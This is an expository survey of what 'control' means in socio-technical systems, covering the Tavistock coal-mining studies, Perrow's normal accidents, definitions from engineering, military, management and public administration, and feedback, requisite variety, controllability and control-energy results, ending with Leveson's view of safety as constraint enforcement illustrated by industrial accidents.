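# What control means over complex socio-technical systems: engineering, organisational and governance views

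## Socio-technical systems and the word "control"

A socio-technical system is a set of people, organisations, rules and machines whose joint behaviour produces a result. In an airline, for example, aircraft, pilots, maintenance crews, timetables and safety regulations all affect whether a flight arrives. If it doesn't, neither the engineering drawings nor the staff handbook alone would explain why. Power grids, hospitals, railways and stock exchanges are also socio-technical systems.

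Many professions speak of controlling such systems. An engineer designs a device that controls a generator's voltage, a general controls forces in the field, a manager controls costs, and a parliament wants the police under democratic control. The word may not mean the same thing each time. This matters in practice because, after a blackout or a crash, people who ask who was in control can get several answers, each correct in a different sense of the word.

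### Coal mines and the origin of the term

The term "socio-technical" comes from British coal mining. In 1949 the Tavistock Institute, a London centre for research on human relations, was looking for new working practices that might raise output without much new capital. Coal was the country's chief source of power, but output in the newly nationalised mines was not keeping pace with mechanisation, and absenteeism averaged 20 per cent. Trist, a founding member, recalls in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981) that Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the Institute, visited his old colliery in South Yorkshire and returned with news of a seam called the Haighmoor.

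Mechanised pits mostly used the "longwall" method. Many men worked a long coal face, each doing a single task, and supervisors coordinated all the work, using methods that had become coercive. On the Haighmoor's short face, groups of miners swapped jobs and shifts among themselves and ran their own affairs with little supervision. They had few accidents, low absence and high output. The coal industry's regional board still stopped the research. It feared the change in power that would follow if work groups ran themselves, and argued that whatever worked on a short face would fail on a long one.

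The researchers answered that argument with a later study in Durham, where they found groups of 40 to 50 men running the ordinary longwall cycle by themselves. Their output was 25 per cent higher than on a comparison face with the same equipment and conditions, and their rates of accidents, sickness and absence were half as high. The exact figures deserve some caution because they come from a single comparison by researchers who favoured the new arrangement. The National Coal Board did not dispute them, but it had no wish to act on them.

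Trist concluded that a workplace's performance depends on the fit between its technology and its social organisation. In *Socio-Technical Approach*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues trace the idea to the first mining study, which Trist and Bamforth published in 1951. Trist's colleague Fred Emery wanted to reserve the term "socio-technical" for organisations that depend directly on their equipment for what they produce. Later usage is broader and includes the regulators and rules around a mine as well as the mine itself. Control was part of the subject from the start, because mechanisation had moved it from the men at the coalface to their supervisors, and the Haighmoor groups had taken some of it back.

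### Complexity and coupling

Some socio-technical systems are much harder to control than others. The best-known explanation comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who began with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve failed and the reactor lost coolant. An emergency system pumped in water, and pressure then rose in the pressuriser while it fell in the reactor core. The operators saw the rise, feared that they were overfilling the pressuriser, and cut back the water, which made a serious accident worse. Perrow points out in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* that at least some experts had recommended exactly this response some months before.

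This is an example of interactive complexity, which *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines as the potential for components to interact in unfamiliar or unplanned ways, producing sequences of events that people cannot see or cannot immediately understand. Perrow's other property is tight coupling, which means that a change in one part quickly affects the others and there is little slack to correct it.

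The "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010 is an example of tight coupling. A fund manager's sale of $4.1 billion of futures contracts set off rapid buying and selling by automated trading programs, and the Dow Jones index fell by more than 600 points in about ten minutes. The index recovered most of the loss within minutes. Sommerville, Cliff and colleagues (2011), in *Large-scale Complex IT Systems*, stress that no software bug caused the crash. The programs belonged to competing firms, and their interaction created conditions that none of the firms had foreseen.

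Complexity and tight coupling can occur separately. According to PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a note on Perrow's later book of that name, many health care organisations are complex in his sense, but only hospitals are also tightly coupled, because a process there must finish within a certain time once it has begun.

Perrow thought accidents were inevitable wherever the two properties occur together, because "the complexity of systems outruns all controls". Dulac and colleagues find this too pessimistic. They argue that the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, which does add complexity, but that designers can also simplify a system or loosen its couplings. In air traffic control, their example, designers divided the sky into sectors with carefully limited handovers, and the rules keep aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake.

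Loose coupling also has a drawback, which the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979 illustrates. In September 1977, operators at a plant in Ohio had made the same mistake with the same kind of equipment, at low power and without damage. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer wrote a memo proposing a warning to every plant that used it, but the memo had still not left the company when the accident happened. Perrow attributes this to the slack between organisations, which protects each of them from the others' troubles but also makes it harder for warnings to get through.

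### What four fields mean by control

The *Introduction* on FBSwiki, the online companion to Åström and Murray's control engineering textbook *Feedback Systems*, defines control as the use of algorithms and feedback in engineered systems. An older engineering definition, closer to ordinary speech, describes the aim as making some output behave in a desired way by manipulating some input. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) quote it in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, as part of a survey of what various fields mean by "control".

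NATO's doctrine for joint operations, *AJP-3*, defines control as the authority a commander exercises over part of the activities of subordinate organisations, or of other organisations not normally under their command, together with responsibility for implementing orders. Command is broader and covers direction, intent and personal accountability. The same paragraph also describes control as a capability to keep operations moving in the chosen direction and change course in good time, which is very like an engineer's feedback loop. *Mapping of C2* (2020), from NATO's own centre for the study of command and control (C2COE), reports that some authors find the official explanations of the two terms circular.

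Management writers focus on the people who carry out a plan. In Anthony and Govindarajan's textbook definition, which Chin and colleagues also quote, control is the process by which managers ensure that the people they supervise implement the intended strategies. Public administration has no equally established definition, but control there usually covers the means by which legislatures, ministers, courts and auditors direct officials and keep them within their mandate. One of those means is accountability in Mark Bovens's sense, a duty to explain one's conduct to a forum that can judge it.

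| Field | What control is | Who sets the aim | How anyone checks the result | Does the controlled party have its own aims? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control engineering | Acting on an input, with feedback, so that an output behaves as desired | A designer or user outside the loop | Sensors | No |
| Military command | A commander's authority over part of the activities of other organisations | The commander, within a mission that political leaders approve | Reports on the progress of operations | Yes, though subordinates have a duty to obey |
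| Management | The process of getting supervised people to implement a strategy | Senior managers | Accounts, targets, appraisals | Yes |
| Public administration | The means of directing officials and keeping them within their mandate | Law and elected politicians, who may disagree | Audit, parliamentary questions, court review | Yes, including professional judgement that the law may protect |

All four uses involve an aim, a means of acting and some check on the result. They differ in who sets the aim. An engineer can take the desired voltage as given, whereas in government the aim itself is often disputed. They also differ in what or whom is being controlled. A miner, unlike a furnace, has a stake in how the work is run and can resist an instruction, bargain over it or improve on it. NATO acknowledges that the most a commander can achieve with civilian partners outside the chain of command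 may be to coordinate with them and avoid mutual interference.

### Control and its neighbours

Several other relations look like control and are easy to confuse with it. A railway helps to separate them.

A saboteur who cuts a signal cable can stop a train on purpose, but causing that outcome does not amount to controlling the railway. Control would require being able to get a different result if one wanted it, and to maintain that result when something else goes wrong. The saboteur can do neither, and neither could the fund manager whose sale set off the Flash Crash.

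Passengers influence the timetable, because the operator puts on more trains where more people travel, but no passenger can choose it. Control differs from influence in how reliably a party gets what it is aiming for, which is a matter of degree. Social theorists still dispute the distinction. Chin and colleagues discuss two of them, Watson and Brezovec, who hold that outsiders can only "perturb" a social system and never command it. Chin and colleagues reply that someone who understands how a system works, and can shape its conditions so that it reliably yields the desired outcome, is in control "imperfectly, but meaningfully". That seems right but incomplete, because it depends heavily on what counts as "reliably", which they deliberately leave to context. A transport ministry that got the punctuality it wanted in seven years out of ten could be described either as perturbing the rail system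 or as controlling it imperfectly.

Prediction is easier to distinguish from control. Astronomers can predict the time of sunrise to within a minute or so, but nobody controls it. Chin and colleagues use the sunrise to rule out goals that would come about without any action. The test is whether the result changes when the supposed controller is removed. Control can also work without much prediction. For example, a simple thermostat keeps a room warm without forecasting the weather.

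A minister may have legal authority over the railway, including the power to set its budget and dismiss its board, and still be unable to stop a particular train. A signaller with very little authority can stop it at once. People have authority if others are bound to obey them, but they have control only if the trains run differently as a result. The definitions in the table differ on this point. If control is a kind of authority, the minister has it by virtue of the office. If it means making an output behave as desired, the minister has to show that the orders take effect. The answer also depends on the time scale, because the signaller decides what happens in the next minute, while over ten years the minister may determine through the budget whether the line exists at all.

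A person can be responsible for an outcome, in the sense of having to answer for it, without having controlled it. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, believed that the bow doors were closed when he gave the order to sail. They were open, and the bridge had no indicator to show it. He was responsible for the ship but lacked control in this respect, because he had no means of knowing the state of the doors. Control can also exist without responsibility, as when a thermostat controls the temperature of a room.

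### The parts of a control loop

That thermostat is also the simplest example for learning the vocabulary. Someone turns the dial to 20 degrees, which fixes the set point, or goal. A sensor measures the air. The thermostat starts the heater when the reading is below 20 and stops it when the reading reaches 20. The thermostat is the controller, which is whatever chooses actions to bring a process to a goal or keep it within limits. The heated room is the controlled process. The temperature reading is feedback, which is information about the state of the process that returns to the controller and changes its next action. Engineers call a system without feedback, such as a heater on a timer, open loop.

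The controller also needs a representation of what it controls, which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson calls the process model in *Engineering a Safer World*. A thermostat's model contains the current temperature, the set point and perhaps a few rules about how heating changes the temperature. The model needed for air traffic control is enormous, and in a human controller it is a mental model. Leveson lists four conditions for control: a goal, a way to act, a way to observe, and a model. Because she writes about safety, she is most concerned with goals that are constraints, or limits on behaviour that a controller must enforce. Keeping a room at 20 degrees is an ordinary goal, while never letting it fall below 5, in case the pipes freeze, is a constraint that allows any temperature above 5.

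Even this loop can fail. If someone hangs the sensor above a radiator, the thermostat will work as designed but the room will stay cold, because the thermostat's process model no longer matches the room. If the heater is too small for the coldest night, no setting of the dial will help, because the system lacks what cyberneticians call requisite variety. Long delays between heating and measurement can make the loop unstable, so that the temperature swings instead of settling.

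The same terms describe the accident at Three Mile Island. The operators had a goal, working controls and a reading of rising pressure, but they lacked a correct model of what the reading meant for the core. Interactive complexity causes harm by distorting the controller's model of the process, and tight coupling adds to it by leaving too little time to correct that model.

Leveson extends the control loop to the upper levels of an organisation. She argues that the manager of an oil refinery needs a process model that covers the state of the safety equipment, the training of the workforce and how far people follow the rules, while the chief executive of the parent company needs a broader, less detailed one. On this account the thermostat, the manager and the chief executive all exercise the same kind of control, and so would a regulator above them.

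Other features of the thermostat carry over less easily. Murrill's *Fundamentals of Process Control Theory* describes a home heating loop in which the number of people in the room and what they are doing count as disturbances, like the weather outside. A manager or a minister is trying to control the people themselves. The people in the room can open a window or put a cold cloth over the sensor. They may also dispute who had the right to set the dial at 20, and a court may agree with them. The loop contains no equivalent of that dispute, which lawyers and political theorists would put at the centre of what control means.

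There are two ways to understand the wide use of the word "control". Engineers, commanders, managers and legislators may all be describing one relation at different scales, with sensors of varying quality and processes that are easier or harder to direct. Some recent writers take this view and propose a single definition, the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. Alternatively, the word may cover several relations, such as steering a process, holding authority over people and being able to call them to account, which often but not always occur together.

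## Feedback, variety and controllability in engineering

Control engineers use the narrowest and most exact of the four notions of control. They have theorems about when control is possible. Each theorem has stated assumptions, so we can check how many hold for a railway company or a ministry.

### Open and closed loops

An open-loop controller, such as a heater on a timer, follows a plan fixed in advance, whereas a closed-loop controller, such as a thermostat, uses feedback. The centrifugal governor, which James Watt used to keep a steam engine at a steady speed, is an early industrial example of a closed loop. As Liu and Barabási (2016) explain in *Control principles of complex systems*, the engine spins a pair of weights around an axis, and when it runs faster the weights swing outwards. Their movement works a valve that lets in less steam, so the engine slows and the weights drop back.

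The governor makes the same correction whether the engine sped up because of a hotter boiler or a lighter load. The main advantage of feedback is that it works without information about the cause. An open-loop plan allows only for what the planner foresaw, and Liu and Barabási note that even a mathematically optimal one tends to be very sensitive to noise.

Feedback can correct an error only after it has occurred. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, illustrate this with a cow. A centre in the cow's brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat, but only after the blood has cooled. If an experimenter blows ice-cold air past the animal, though, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold. Engineers use the term feedforward for reacting to a cause before it produces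 an error. Conant and Ashby rank it above feedback because it can, in principle, prevent the error altogether. But a controller can react this way only to causes it has sensors for, so the cow still needs the slower reflex for the others.

### How delay turns a correction into a swing

Feedback also takes time to arrive. Suppose that a controller wants to keep some error x at zero, and in each period removes a fixed multiple k of the error it reads:

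x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t)

Each period multiplies the error by 1 − k, so the error dies out when 1 − k lies between −1 and 1, that is, when 0 < k < 2. If k is between 1 and 2, the controller overshoots, but each overshoot is smaller than the last.

Now suppose that the reading is one period old:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1)

The table shows both cases with k = 1.2, after a disturbance pushes the error from 0 to 10 in period 0.

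| Period | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh reading | 10.0 | −2.0 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Reading one period old | 10.0 | 10.0 | −2.0 | −14.0 | −11.6 | 5.2 | 19.1 | 12.9 | −10.1 | −25.5 |

With the fresh reading, the error is almost gone after four periods. With the old reading, the controller does nothing at first because it still reads zero. It then makes the right correction, which takes the error to −2. In the next period it still reads 10, so it subtracts another 12 from an error that is already negative. The peaks grow from 10 to 14, 19, 26 and 33.

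The limit comes from solutions in which each period multiplies the error by the same number z. These satisfy z² − z + k = 0. When k is greater than 1/4, the equation has two complex solutions, both of size √k, so the swings change by a factor of √k each period. For k = 1.2 they grow by about 9.5 per cent a period. At k = 1 they stay the same size, and below 1 they die out. A one-period delay therefore halves the range of safe corrections, from 0 < k < 2 to 0 < k < 1.

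One remedy is to make smaller corrections. With k = 0.25 and the same delay, the error goes 10, 10, 7.5, 5, 3.1, 1.9 and so on to zero without swinging. The other is to predict the current error, which a controller can do by storing its last correction and adding it to the old reading. Prediction restores the full range, but only if the controller's model of the process is right and nothing new has happened since that reading.

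Institutions often act on outdated information. Chin and colleagues list lagging indicators and mistimed actions among the ways a control loop can fail. A government that sets the number of medical school places by the current shortage of doctors will see the effect about ten years later. If it responds in full to the same shortage every year, ignoring the students already in training, it will end up with too many doctors and may then cut places just as sharply.

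### Requisite variety

A controller with up-to-date information may still lack a suitable action. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, formalised this idea as a game in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). A disturbance determines the row of a table, the regulator sees the row and chooses a column, and the entry where they meet is the outcome.

For example, a storm raises the water in a reservoir by 1 to 12 centimetres, and the keeper can then release 0, 1 or 2 centimetres. The entries are the final levels, in centimetres above normal. Bold marks the keeper's best choices if the aim is to have as few different levels as possible.

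| Rise | Release 0 | Release 1 | Release 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **1** | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | **1** | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | **1** |
| 4 | **4** | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | **4** | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | **4** |
| 7 | **7** | 6 | 5 |
| 8 | 8 | **7** | 6 |
| 9 | 9 | 8 | **7** |
| 10 | **10** | 9 | 8 |
| 11 | 11 | **10** | 9 |
| 12 | 12 | 11 | **10** |

The keeper reduces the outcomes to four levels (1, 4, 7 and 10), and no rule could do better. This limit assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so the same release after two different storms always gives two different levels. Each level can then appear at most three times in the table, once per column, so the twelve entries needed for twelve storms must include at least four levels. In general, r disturbances and c responses leave at least r/c outcomes, a result known as Ashby's law of requisite variety.

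On a logarithmic scale the division becomes a subtraction, so the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the responses. The 12 storms have a variety of about 3.58 bits and the three releases about 1.58 bits, so the outcomes have a variety of at least 2 bits, or four levels.

Ashby also proved the law for disturbances that vary continually with unequal probabilities. The measure of variety there is Claude Shannon's entropy H, roughly the average number of bits it takes to identify a variable's value. Let D be the disturbance, R the response and E the outcome, and let H_D(R) be the uncertainty about R that remains for someone who knows D. The assumption about columns becomes H_R(E) ≥ H_R(D), meaning that for a given response the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. Then:

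H(D) + H_D(R) = H(R) + H_R(D) ≤ H(R) + H_R(E) ≤ H(R) + H(E)

and therefore

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H_D(R) − H(R)

The term H_D(R) measures regulator activity unrelated to the disturbance, which only raises the minimum of H(E). If the disturbance fully determines the regulator's response, the term is zero and the bound becomes H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R), the same subtraction as before.

A controller can need less variety than its environment, because buffering can make different disturbances have the same effect. *The Law of Requisite Variety* (Heylighen and Joslyn, Principia Cybernetica Web, 2001) points out that a stronger version of the law, which people often quote and which requires at least as much variety in the controller as in the environment, is false in general because it leaves out buffering. If a marsh upstream of the reservoir evened out the storms in pairs, so that rises of 1 and 2 had the same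 effect, each level would appear twice in a column and the minimum would fall from four levels to two. Heylighen and Joslyn's own example is a bacterium, which survives in a complicated environment with only two actions, moving randomly at a faster or slower rate.

The law also counts outcomes regardless of how good they are. A keeper who only has to keep the water below 11 centimetres can release 2 centimetres after every storm and never fail, without ever varying the response. Holding a process to a single value takes many more different responses than keeping it within a wide limit.

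Ashby stressed that the law of requisite variety "owes nothing to experiment". It is a fact about tables, so no new machine can overturn it, but it is also only as informative as the table it is applied to. The rows and columns are easy to list for a camera or a reservoir but not for a country, though Ashby applied the law there too. He argued from it that Hitler's power to regulate Germany was only that of one man, even though people described his control as total. Ashby added that the chief virtue of this statement was its exactness, and that the future would have to test it.

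One of the book's exercises is more useful for thinking about organisations. A general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers each send him intelligence at 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, with two bits to the letter. He therefore receives 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 per cent of the enemy's ten million. If he dictates orders at 500 bits a minute for 12 hours, he sends out only 360,000, so complete regulation is impossible for him. Real armies can still fight, partly because most of the enemy's possible movements don't affect the result, and partly because the general's officers respond to many of the others without asking him. Both points also apply to the dictator, whose officials supplied variety he lacked.

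Ashby distinguished regulation, which holds an outcome steady against disturbances, from control, which is the power to choose the outcome. Control depends on regulation, because disturbances would otherwise change the chosen outcome. Someone who can set a perfect regulator's target gets whatever outcome they choose.

### Whether a good regulator needs a model

The keeper's rule takes account of the storms, which raises the question of how much a regulator must know about what it regulates. Conant and Ashby's title is "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System", and their abstract calls making a model "necessary". Their theorem makes a weaker claim, that the simplest optimal regulator maps each state of the system to one definite action, where "optimal" means that the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible.

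The first step of the proof is that, in any given state, all of an optimal regulator's actions must lead to the same outcome. If some led to outcome 1 and others to outcome 2, the regulator could shift probability towards whichever outcome was already more common overall. This would make the outcomes more uneven and so lower their entropy, which means the regulator was not optimal. (Going from a 60–40 split to 70–30, for example, lowers the entropy from 0.97 bits to 0.88.) The second step is that if several actions lead to the same outcome in a given state, the regulator can drop all but one of them without loss, which leaves a mapping from states to actions.

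By this standard, the keeper's list of releases is a model of the storms, although it would not help anyone forecast the next storm or explain the last one. John Wentworth objects in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that even a regulator that only copies its input to its output would count as containing a model. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly, although working out the state from incomplete evidence is most of what people usually mean by modelling. Conant and Ashby conceded that some equally successful regulators are not models, and called these unnecessarily complex. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) concludes that Conant and Ashby's paper does not establish what its title claims, and mentions simulated creatures from artificial-life research that carry out their tasks with no apparent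 internal model.

Both critics offer a replacement. Wentworth shows that a regulator must store a real model, meaning probabilities for the possible states, under four conditions: it decides optimally, it receives information in stages, it stores no more information than it needs, and later information determines which of many different problems it will face. Virgo and colleagues prove a weaker result under far weaker conditions. Whenever a system regulates successfully, an observer can consistently describe it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. Those beliefs may be trivial, and they depend on what the observer takes the system's goal to be.

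The internal model principle of Francis and Wonham is a stricter result in control theory related to the theorem, and *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) compares the two. Under the principle, a controller can perfectly regulate against a given class of disturbances only if it contains a copy of the dynamics that generate them. Suppose the controller in the delay example has a fresh reading, but a steady inflow adds 1 to the error every period. With k = 0.5, the error settles at 2, because only an error of 2 produces a correction of 1. To remove this error, the controller must also keep a running total of past errors and act on that total. The total stops changing only when the error reaches zero, and by then the correction based on it exactly matches the inflow.

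Conant and Ashby's theorem therefore does not provide general support for Leveson's claim that control requires a process model. The case for requiring one is strongest where a controller faces delays, incomplete evidence or persistent disturbances, as operators of power plants and aircraft do.

### Controllability and observability

Requisite variety concerns the number of responses. A related question is whether the available inputs can reach every part of a system. Engineers call a system controllable if suitable inputs can take it from any state to any other in finite time. In the 1960s Rudolf Kalman found a test for linear systems, which have the form

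dx/dt = Ax + Bu

Here x is the list of N numbers that describe the state, u is the list of inputs, the matrix A records how the parts affect one another, and the matrix B records where the inputs enter. Kalman's test joins B, AB, A²B and so on up to A^(N−1)B side by side into one matrix. The columns of B give the directions in which the inputs push the state immediately, those of AB give the directions into which that push then spreads, and each later block follows the spread one step further. The system is controllable if and only if the combined matrix has rank N, meaning that N of its columns are linearly independent.

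A motor changes the speed of a trolley on a rail, and the speed changes the trolley's position. With the state written as (speed, position), the equations give B = (1, 0) and AB = (0, 1). These vectors are linearly independent, so the controllability matrix [B AB] has rank 2 and one motor can bring the trolley to any position at any speed.

Two identical rooms whose heaters share one dial form a system that is not controllable. Each room's temperature x, measured from the outside temperature, follows dx/dt = −x + u. This gives B = (1, 1) and AB = (−1, −1), which are parallel, so the rank is only 1. Subtracting one room's equation from the other's cancels the input, so the temperature difference between the rooms shrinks at a rate the dial does not affect. The dial can make both rooms warm or both cold, but if they start at the same temperature, it can never make one warmer than the other.

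Observability is the corresponding property for sensors. A system is observable if someone who watches its outputs over time can work out the state it started in. A record of the trolley's position is enough, because its speed follows from how the position changes. A record of speed alone leaves the starting position unknown, because the trolley could have moved at the same speeds from anywhere on the rail. In the two-room example, a meter that shows only the sum of the two temperatures can never show which room is warmer.

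Controllability means being able to reach a state, not necessarily to stay in it. The motor can bring the trolley to the 100-metre mark at 5 metres per second, but a moment later the trolley is somewhere else. Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2013) emphasise this limit in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*. To hold several quantities at chosen values, a controller needs at least as many independent inputs as there are quantities, even if one input is enough to reach every state. In practice, most regulation involves holding a quantity, such as the voltage of a grid, at a chosen value.

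### How many inputs a network needs

Kalman's test is hard to apply to a large network, because most link strengths are unknown and the calculation becomes numerically unreliable. Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of complex networks*, avoided these problems by using an older idea, structural controllability. A system is structurally controllable if some choice of link strengths makes it controllable. Almost all choices then do so, so it is enough to know which links exist.

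Their method finds the smallest number of "driver nodes", the nodes that need an input signal of their own. It does this by finding a maximum matching, the largest possible set of links in which no two links start at the same node or end at the same node. Every node without a matching link pointing at it needs its own input. In a chain of four nodes, all three links belong to the matching and only the first node needs an input. In a star, where one central node points to three others, the matching can include only one link because the centre cannot control the outer nodes independently. The centre and two of the outer nodes therefore need their own inputs, three in total.

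Liu and colleagues applied the method to 37 real networks. The table gives a selection.

| Network | Nodes | Share of driver nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Gene regulation in yeast (larger dataset) | 4,441 | 96.5% |
| Ownership among US corporations | 7,253 | 82.0% |
| Little Rock food web | 183 | 54.1% |
| Texas power grid | 4,889 | 32.5% |
| Mobile phone contacts | 36,595 | 20.4% |
| Trust among college students | 32 | 18.8% |
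| Staff of a consulting firm | 46 | 4.3% |
| Staff of a manufacturing company | 77 | 1.3% |

In "Controllability of complex networks", Liu, Slotine and Barabási found that gene networks need many inputs and social networks need few. They had expected gene networks to need few, since the function of these networks is to control a cell, and had thought that social networks might need many. When they rewired each network at random but kept each node's number of incoming and outgoing links, the number of driver nodes (those that need an input) hardly changed. They concluded that this number depends mainly on how many links the nodes have, and that sparse, uneven networks are the hardest to control. The driver nodes also tended not to be the best-connected ones.

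The mathematics behind the last row of the table assumes that every employee responds to colleagues in fixed proportion, like a mechanical part. The row therefore does not show that one person could steer all 77 employees of the manufacturing company into any combination of states, even though that is its literal meaning.

Cowan and colleagues raise a more technical objection to the model of Liu and colleagues, in which a node changes only when something else acts on it. Most parts of real systems also change on their own, as when molecules decay, animals die and rooms cool down. Including this in the model adds a link from each node to itself. These links form a complete matching, which leaves no node unmatched, so a single input signal is enough to control any network. Cowan and colleagues call this conclusion neither reasonable nor practical, and take it as a sign that structural controllability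 is the wrong tool for the purpose.

The two rooms illustrate the objection. If one room loses heat twice as fast as the other, then B = (1, 1) and AB = (−1, −2). The rank is now 2, so the one dial can, in theory, bring the rooms to any pair of temperatures. Liu and Barabási reply that this requires the nodes' own dynamics to differ. If those dynamics are identical, Kalman's matrix has the same rank as it would without them, and the original numbers still hold. Both sides are right about the mathematics, so the number of inputs a network needs depends on details that a map of its links does not contain.

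### Control energy

In *Q: Is Control controlled by its need to control?* (2011), the statistician Cosma Shalizi made a simpler point about the dispute. A system is controllable if a suitable control signal exists, even if no one could ever apply it.

Engineers measure the effort by "control energy", the integral of the squared input over time, which need not be energy in the physical sense. For a stable system that starts at rest and has unlimited time, the least energy that reaches a state x is xᵀG⁻¹x, where G is a matrix called the controllability Gramian. For two rooms that lose heat at rates a₁ and a₂, the entries of G are 1/(aᵢ + aⱼ), which gives these results:

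| Heat-loss rates | Kalman rank | Energy to warm both rooms by 1 degree | Energy to warm one by 1 degree and cool the other by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 2 | Impossible |
| 1 and 1.01 | 2 | 4 | About 325,000 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 6 | 102 |

The rooms in the middle row pass Kalman's test, but separating their temperatures takes about 80,000 times as much control effort as moving them together, more than any real heating system could supply. Cowan and colleagues call such systems "almost uncontrollable" and argue that in practice it matters more to know whether a system is close to uncontrollable than whether it is controllable. Engineers generally treat changes that require so much effort as unachievable.

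Controlling a large network through a few nodes takes far more energy than controlling a small one. Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues (2015), in *Spectrum of controlling and observing complex networks*, found that when every node has its own input, the energy needed for the most difficult change of state grows more slowly than the number of nodes, N. With only one driver node (a node that receives an input directly), it grows exponentially with N, and with N_D driver nodes it grows roughly as e^(N/N_D). When they tried to control models of real networks through a single node, including a test power grid and a network of email contacts, the energy needed for different directions of change ranged over more than a hundred orders of magnitude.

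Chen, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Energy scaling and reduction in controlling complex networks*, tested 17 of the real networks that Liu and colleagues had studied, using the driver nodes that the matching method selects. Fifteen required unrealistically high energies. In some, certain nodes never reached their target states even with unlimited energy. Chen and colleagues attribute most of the energy required to the longest chain between a driver node and a node it must influence. The energy rises exponentially with the chain's length, and even seven links can be too many. Adding inputs beyond the theoretical minimum reduces the energy. In an electrical circuit of seven units, one extra input in the middle of the chain cut it by nearly ten orders of magnitude.

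The path to a target state can also make control impractical. Liu and Barabási report a result by Sun and Motter that, with fewer inputs than state variables, the path requiring the least energy between two neighbouring states usually takes a long detour. For example, if the trolley is moving forwards and has to be one metre further back at the same speed, it must stop, reverse and then speed up forwards again. This detour is harmless on an empty rail, but in a chemical plant the states along the way might include an explosion.

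The tests can also class a controllable system as uncontrollable. Near a standstill, the linear approximation to a car's motion includes no sideways movement, so the car fails Kalman's test, yet drivers can park at the kerb by combining steering with moving forwards and backwards. Most real systems are nonlinear, and Liu and Barabási doubt that a theory as general as the linear one is feasible for them. Showing that a model is controllable is therefore weak evidence that the real system can be controlled in practice, unless it comes with estimates of the effort required, the route the system would take and the model's accuracy.

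### Where people and institutions break the assumptions

All these results depend on knowing the dynamics. Kalman's test requires A and B, and even the structural version needs a correct map of the links. Liu and Barabási acknowledge that the map, the equations or the values in them are missing for most complex systems. People may also change their behaviour once they learn how someone is trying to control it. Drivers who know where the speed cameras are can brake before each one and accelerate after it, so a model based on their earlier behaviour no longer fits.

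The theorems also assume that the goal is already set, like the temperature on a thermostat. In Ashby's scheme, someone outside the regulator chooses the target, and in the framework of Virgo and colleagues, the observer specifies the set of acceptable states. Engineers can easily handle a changing target as long as one recognised person changes it. A railway's passengers, unions, owners and minister may each have a different set of acceptable states, so the same timetable can be well regulated by one standard and out of control by another.

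Finally, the parts of the system have no strategies, so a storm does not adapt to the keeper's habits. Conant and Ashby's proof assumes that the probabilities of the system's states are constant or change only slowly, and in Ashby's game the disturbance moves first and the regulator replies. Public authorities often have to move first. They publish a tax rule, and taxpayers then rearrange their affairs to suit it. If the keeper had to announce the release in advance and an opponent could then choose the storm, the opponent could produce any of the 12 levels in the column for that release, and the keeper's three responses would not reduce the variety at all. Chin and colleagues add that the goals of the people and units inside a system must be sufficiently aligned with the goals of the whole, a condition that has no counterpart in Kalman's test.

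Subordinates' own strategies can also help a controller. A subordinate who understands the aim can deal with disturbances that the superior never hears about, as the Haighmoor miners did when they ran their own shifts. This adds variety where a general or a minister has too little, and avoids the delay of sending a report up and an order back down.

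## Safety as the enforcement of constraints at every level

A computer at a chemical plant in England controlled the flow of catalyst into a batch reactor and the flow of water to a condenser that cooled the reaction. The programmers had instructions to make the computer respond to any fault in the plant by leaving all its settings as they were and sounding an alarm. One day, just after catalyst had gone into the reactor, the computer received a signal that the oil in a gearbox was low. It had only started to increase the cooling water, so when it followed the rule, the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

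In October 1981, Trevor Kletz, a safety specialist at the chemical company ICI, described the accident in *Black Boxes and Accident Investigations*, an issue of his staff newsletter that the Institution of Chemical Engineers has republished. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* used the accident in 2004 to show that accidents can happen without any component failing. The software met its specification, and the damage came from how the parts interacted, which is what Perrow meant by a system accident.

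Her claim needs a small correction, because Kletz adds that when the operators investigated the low oil, they found the level was normal. The signal was false, so something in the measuring equipment had failed, and a better sensor would have prevented the accident that day. But a real shortage of oil at the same moment would have had the same result, because the danger lay in the rule, which the computer applied correctly.

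### Why a reliable system can be unsafe

Leveson defines reliability as the probability that a component will satisfy its specification over time and under given conditions. An engineer can measure this for a single valve on a test bench, but judging the valve's safety requires knowing which plant it will go into and what the other parts do, because safety depends on how the components interact.

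The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a case from the car ferries of Washington State. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The devices worked as designed when the ferries carried the cars with their engines off, so nobody could drive the cars ashore. The whole ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

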